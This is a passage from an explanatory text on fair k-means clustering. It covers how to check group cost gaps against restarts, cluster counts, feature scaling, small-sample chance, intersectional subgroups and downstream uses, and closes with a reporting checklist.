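- **People reassigned.** Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so they first match each old cluster to the new one that overlaps with it most, then count the people who are no longer in the matching cluster.
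- **Feature change.** For each reassigned person, they calculate the shortest distance from that person's features to the boundary between the old cluster and the new one. They average this over everyone who was reassigned.

Under exact mixing in the twelve-person example, one person at kilometre 26 joins the western cluster. The boundary between the original clinics is at kilometre 12, so the feature change is 14 kilometres. All three measures are zero for the socially fair centres because nobody changes cluster. But the six people at kilometre 0 travel half a kilometre further than before, so these measures need to be reported alongside the change in distance.

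The team compared Fair-Lloyd with a mixing method on four data sets, using 600 students and samples of 1,000 people from census, bank and credit card records. Fair-Lloyd generally changed the clusters less and reassigned fewer people, but the people it did reassign were usually further from the boundary. Neither the better-served group nor the worse-served one consistently bore more of the disruption. In the census records, women had the higher average cost, but men bore more of the change for some numbers of clusters.

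The measure also shows which features separate the old cluster from the new one. In the census records with five clusters, marital status accounted for about 55% of the feature change for women under Fair-Lloyd and 49% for men, although sex was not a feature. This suggests that marital status stands in for sex in these data. The measure makes little sense as a description of what people would have to change, since people don't decide whether to marry based on their customer profile.

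### Restarts and the number of clusters

Once the analyst has chosen a clustering, the first check is whether the gap between the groups' average costs persists with other random starts. Suppose there are two clinics to place, and ten members of group A live at kilometre 0, five members of each group at 10, and ten members of group B at 20. One optimal clustering puts the clinics at 5 and 20, which gives group A an average cost of 25 and group B 8.3. The other puts them at 0 and 15, which reverses the two figures. Both have a total cost of 500, so the random start determines which group is worse off.

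A gap between group costs that changes size or direction among runs with nearly the same total cost is a sign of trouble, so the analyst should calculate the group costs for all the good runs. The plain and fair methods should also get the same number of restarts. Otherwise, the price of fairness will partly measure the difference in restarts.

The next check is to repeat the analysis with a few more and a few fewer clusters. In the twelve-person example, a third clinic lowers A's average cost to 0.75 and B's to 4.5. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3.75, but B's cost is now six times A's instead of three. The price of closing the gap rises from 1.08 to 1.21.

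Results on real data can be just as sensitive to the number of clusters. In the experiments by Karra and colleagues, Fair-Lloyd nearly equalised the group costs for students and bank customers whatever the number of clusters. But a noticeable gap remained in the census records with seven clusters, and among credit card customers grouped by marital status for most numbers of clusters. When a method closes the gap for one number of clusters but not the next, the remaining gap may be unavoidable because one group is more spread out, or the algorithm may have stopped at a poor solution. Dickerson and colleagues also complain that many papers try a range of cluster numbers only to illustrate a theorem, without asking how many clusters the data contain.

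### Scaling and dimension reduction

Squared distance adds up the squared differences in every feature, so the units decide how much each feature counts. Suppose half of group A is at −10 and half at 10 on the first feature, and everyone in A is at 0 on the second. Group B is the reverse, at 0 on the first feature and split between −10 and 10 on the second. A single centre at 0 on both features gives each group an average cost of 100. If the analyst doubles the first feature, for example by recording it in half-units, A's average cost rises to 400 and B's stays at 100. Doubling the second feature instead makes B the worse-served group. In both cases, the gap comes entirely from the choice of units.

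Rescaling every feature to the same variance removes the effect of the units, but it also treats every feature as equally important. If distances represent physical journeys, the coordinates should stay in kilometres. If each centre represents a profile, the features that affect the decision should have the most weight.

Dimension reduction can hide a gap as well as create one. If the first feature in this example varied slightly more than the second, principal component analysis with a single component would keep the first and drop the second. Every member of B would then be at the same point, with a cost of 0, although they are still 10 away from the centre on the dropped feature. The analyst should always calculate group costs on the original features, even if the algorithm used compressed ones. If a gap appears, vanishes or changes direction under another defensible scaling, it is due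 more to the preparation of the data than to k-means.

### Chance differences in small groups

The standard error measures how far chance can shift a small group's average cost. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the average is 0.16 for a group of 1,000 and 0.71 for a group of 50. A gap of 1 between these two groups could easily be chance, since the usual margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 1.4 for the smaller group.

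For plain k-means, a shuffling test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The person with the labels keeps the clustering fixed, randomly reassigns the labels many times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large. This works because plain k-means never used the labels. For the twelve people, 30 of the 495 possible labellings give a gap of 6 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The test matters if these twelve people are a sample of a larger population. If they are the whole town, the gap is real for them regardless of the test result.

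The shuffling test doesn't work for socially fair centres, because the algorithm used the real labels to place them. These centres need to be tested on people whose records the algorithm has not used.

### Gaps inside clusters and combinations of attributes

A table of group costs by cluster shows whether equal averages hide opposite gaps, as they do under the socially fair centres.

Average costs can also be equal across each attribute but differ between combinations of attributes. Suppose there are equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, with average costs of 9, 1, 1 and 9. Men and women both average 5, and so do white and Black people, yet white men and Black women have nine times the cost of the others. The analyst should calculate the average for every combination that has enough members. If a combination's average is well above the averages of both groups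 it belongs to, that suggests a disparity the single-attribute averages hide.

Checking only the combinations can fail too, if the measure gives small ones little weight. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, prove this for mixing. They define a subgroup's gap as

(subgroup's share of the population) × Σ |share of everyone in the cluster − share of the subgroup in the cluster|,

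where the sum runs over the clusters. Their example has 256 people and eight yes-or-no attributes, with one person for each combination. Everyone without the first attribute goes to one cluster and everyone with it goes to the other. Each combination's gap is only 1/256, but the gap for the whole group without the first attribute is 1/2, and the two clusters are completely segregated by that attribute.

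Weighting by size causes this. Without the weighting, a subgroup with one member would always have a large gap, because one person can't be spread across several clusters. But in the example, the unweighted gap is 1 for every combination, which would have exposed the segregation.

The result concerns cluster membership and doesn't carry over to unweighted average distances. A whole group's average cost is a weighted average of its subgroups' average costs, so if every subgroup has the same average cost, every whole group does too.

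Lee and colleagues also tested their mixing algorithm on 1,994 US communities with 18 attributes, which produced 1,180 combinations. When the algorithm controlled the gaps for single attributes and pairs of attributes as well as for full combinations, the gaps for single attributes and pairs became much smaller, while those for full combinations became slightly larger.

### People who arrive later

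The comparison by Ghadiri and colleagues did not include a test on held-back records, which every fair method needs. If the gap in cost between groups closes on the records used to place the centres but not on the held-back records, the fairness probably won't carry over to new data.

The population may also change. If two new members of B settled at kilometre 30 after the town had built its socially fair clinics, B's average cost would rise from 5.4 to about 16. The organisation should therefore measure the gap again at regular intervals. It needs the newcomers' group labels to do this, although the clinics can serve them without labels.

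### What happens to the clusters afterwards

Clustering is often only the first step. Dickerson and colleagues warn that later steps can wipe out the gains of a fair clustering or turn them into harm. They give several examples:

- An analyst may flag people far from their centre as anomalies. Proportional mixing can send members of one group to distant centres, so the analyst may flag that group disproportionately. Rules that even out distances can have the opposite effect and hide a record that really is unusual.
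- An analyst may fit a separate simple model to each cluster, on the assumption that its members are alike. In one of their examples, a straight line in each plain cluster separates two classes without error. Mixing the groups merges people who need different lines, and the simple models then make many mistakes.
- An analyst may look at the centres and decide to collect more data on one cluster or to clean another. Nobody can work out the effect on each group without knowing these decisions.

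Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Dwork and Ilvento showing that a process can be unfair even when every stage uses a fair algorithm.

Socially fair centres change who looks unusual. Under plain k-means, six people are 3 kilometres from their clinic, and four of them are members of B. Under the socially fair centres, the two members of A at kilometre 20 are the furthest, at almost 3.9 kilometres. The analyst should compare the groups on the final outcome, such as a loan, a treatment or an anomaly flag, as well as on distance. If the distances are equal and the outcomes still differ, the cause lies in a later step.

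### The data behind the published results

Most published figures for the increase in total cost and the gaps between groups come from a few old data sets. Dickerson and colleagues criticise the field for relying on the University of California, Irvine's public repository, where some of the data were about two decades old. They doubt that all these sets suit clustering, and note that many papers don't explain which features they used, how they prepared them or why. They also object to requiring clusters to be mixed by race or sex in a set of diabetes records, because differences between groups can be medically important. They prefer data from settings with recorded unequal treatment, and praise a study of access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina for its detail.

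The best-known dataset is *Adult*, an extract from the 1994 US census files and the source of the 15% gap between women and men. Lee and colleagues list five numerical features that they use from it. One of them, "fnlwgt", is a survey weight that estimates how many people in the population each record represents, so it isn't a personal trait. After rescaling, it accounts for a fifth of the total variation in those features. Two people can therefore be far apart only because the census sampled people like them at different rates.

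Lee and colleagues also use a newer dataset of about 1.66 million records from the American Community Survey. Newer data avoid the problem of outdated records, but an analyst still has to decide which features to include in the distance calculation. Published estimates of how much fairness raises the total k-means cost are therefore a rough guide at best, and an organisation should measure the increase on its own data.

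### What a report should state

To judge a claim of fairness, a reader needs the report to give the following facts. The right-hand column lists them for the socially fair clustering of the twelve people.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who saw the group labels, and when | The team that placed the centres saw them; the software that assigns newcomers does not |
| Measure | Mean squared distance to the nearest centre, in square kilometres, for each group |
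| Group costs and gap before | A 3, B 9, gap 6 |
| Group costs and gap after | A 5.4, B 5.4, gap 0 |
| Total cost before and after | 60 and 65, a price of fairness of 1.08 |
| Spread over restarts | None; all six pairs of starting places gave the same clustering |
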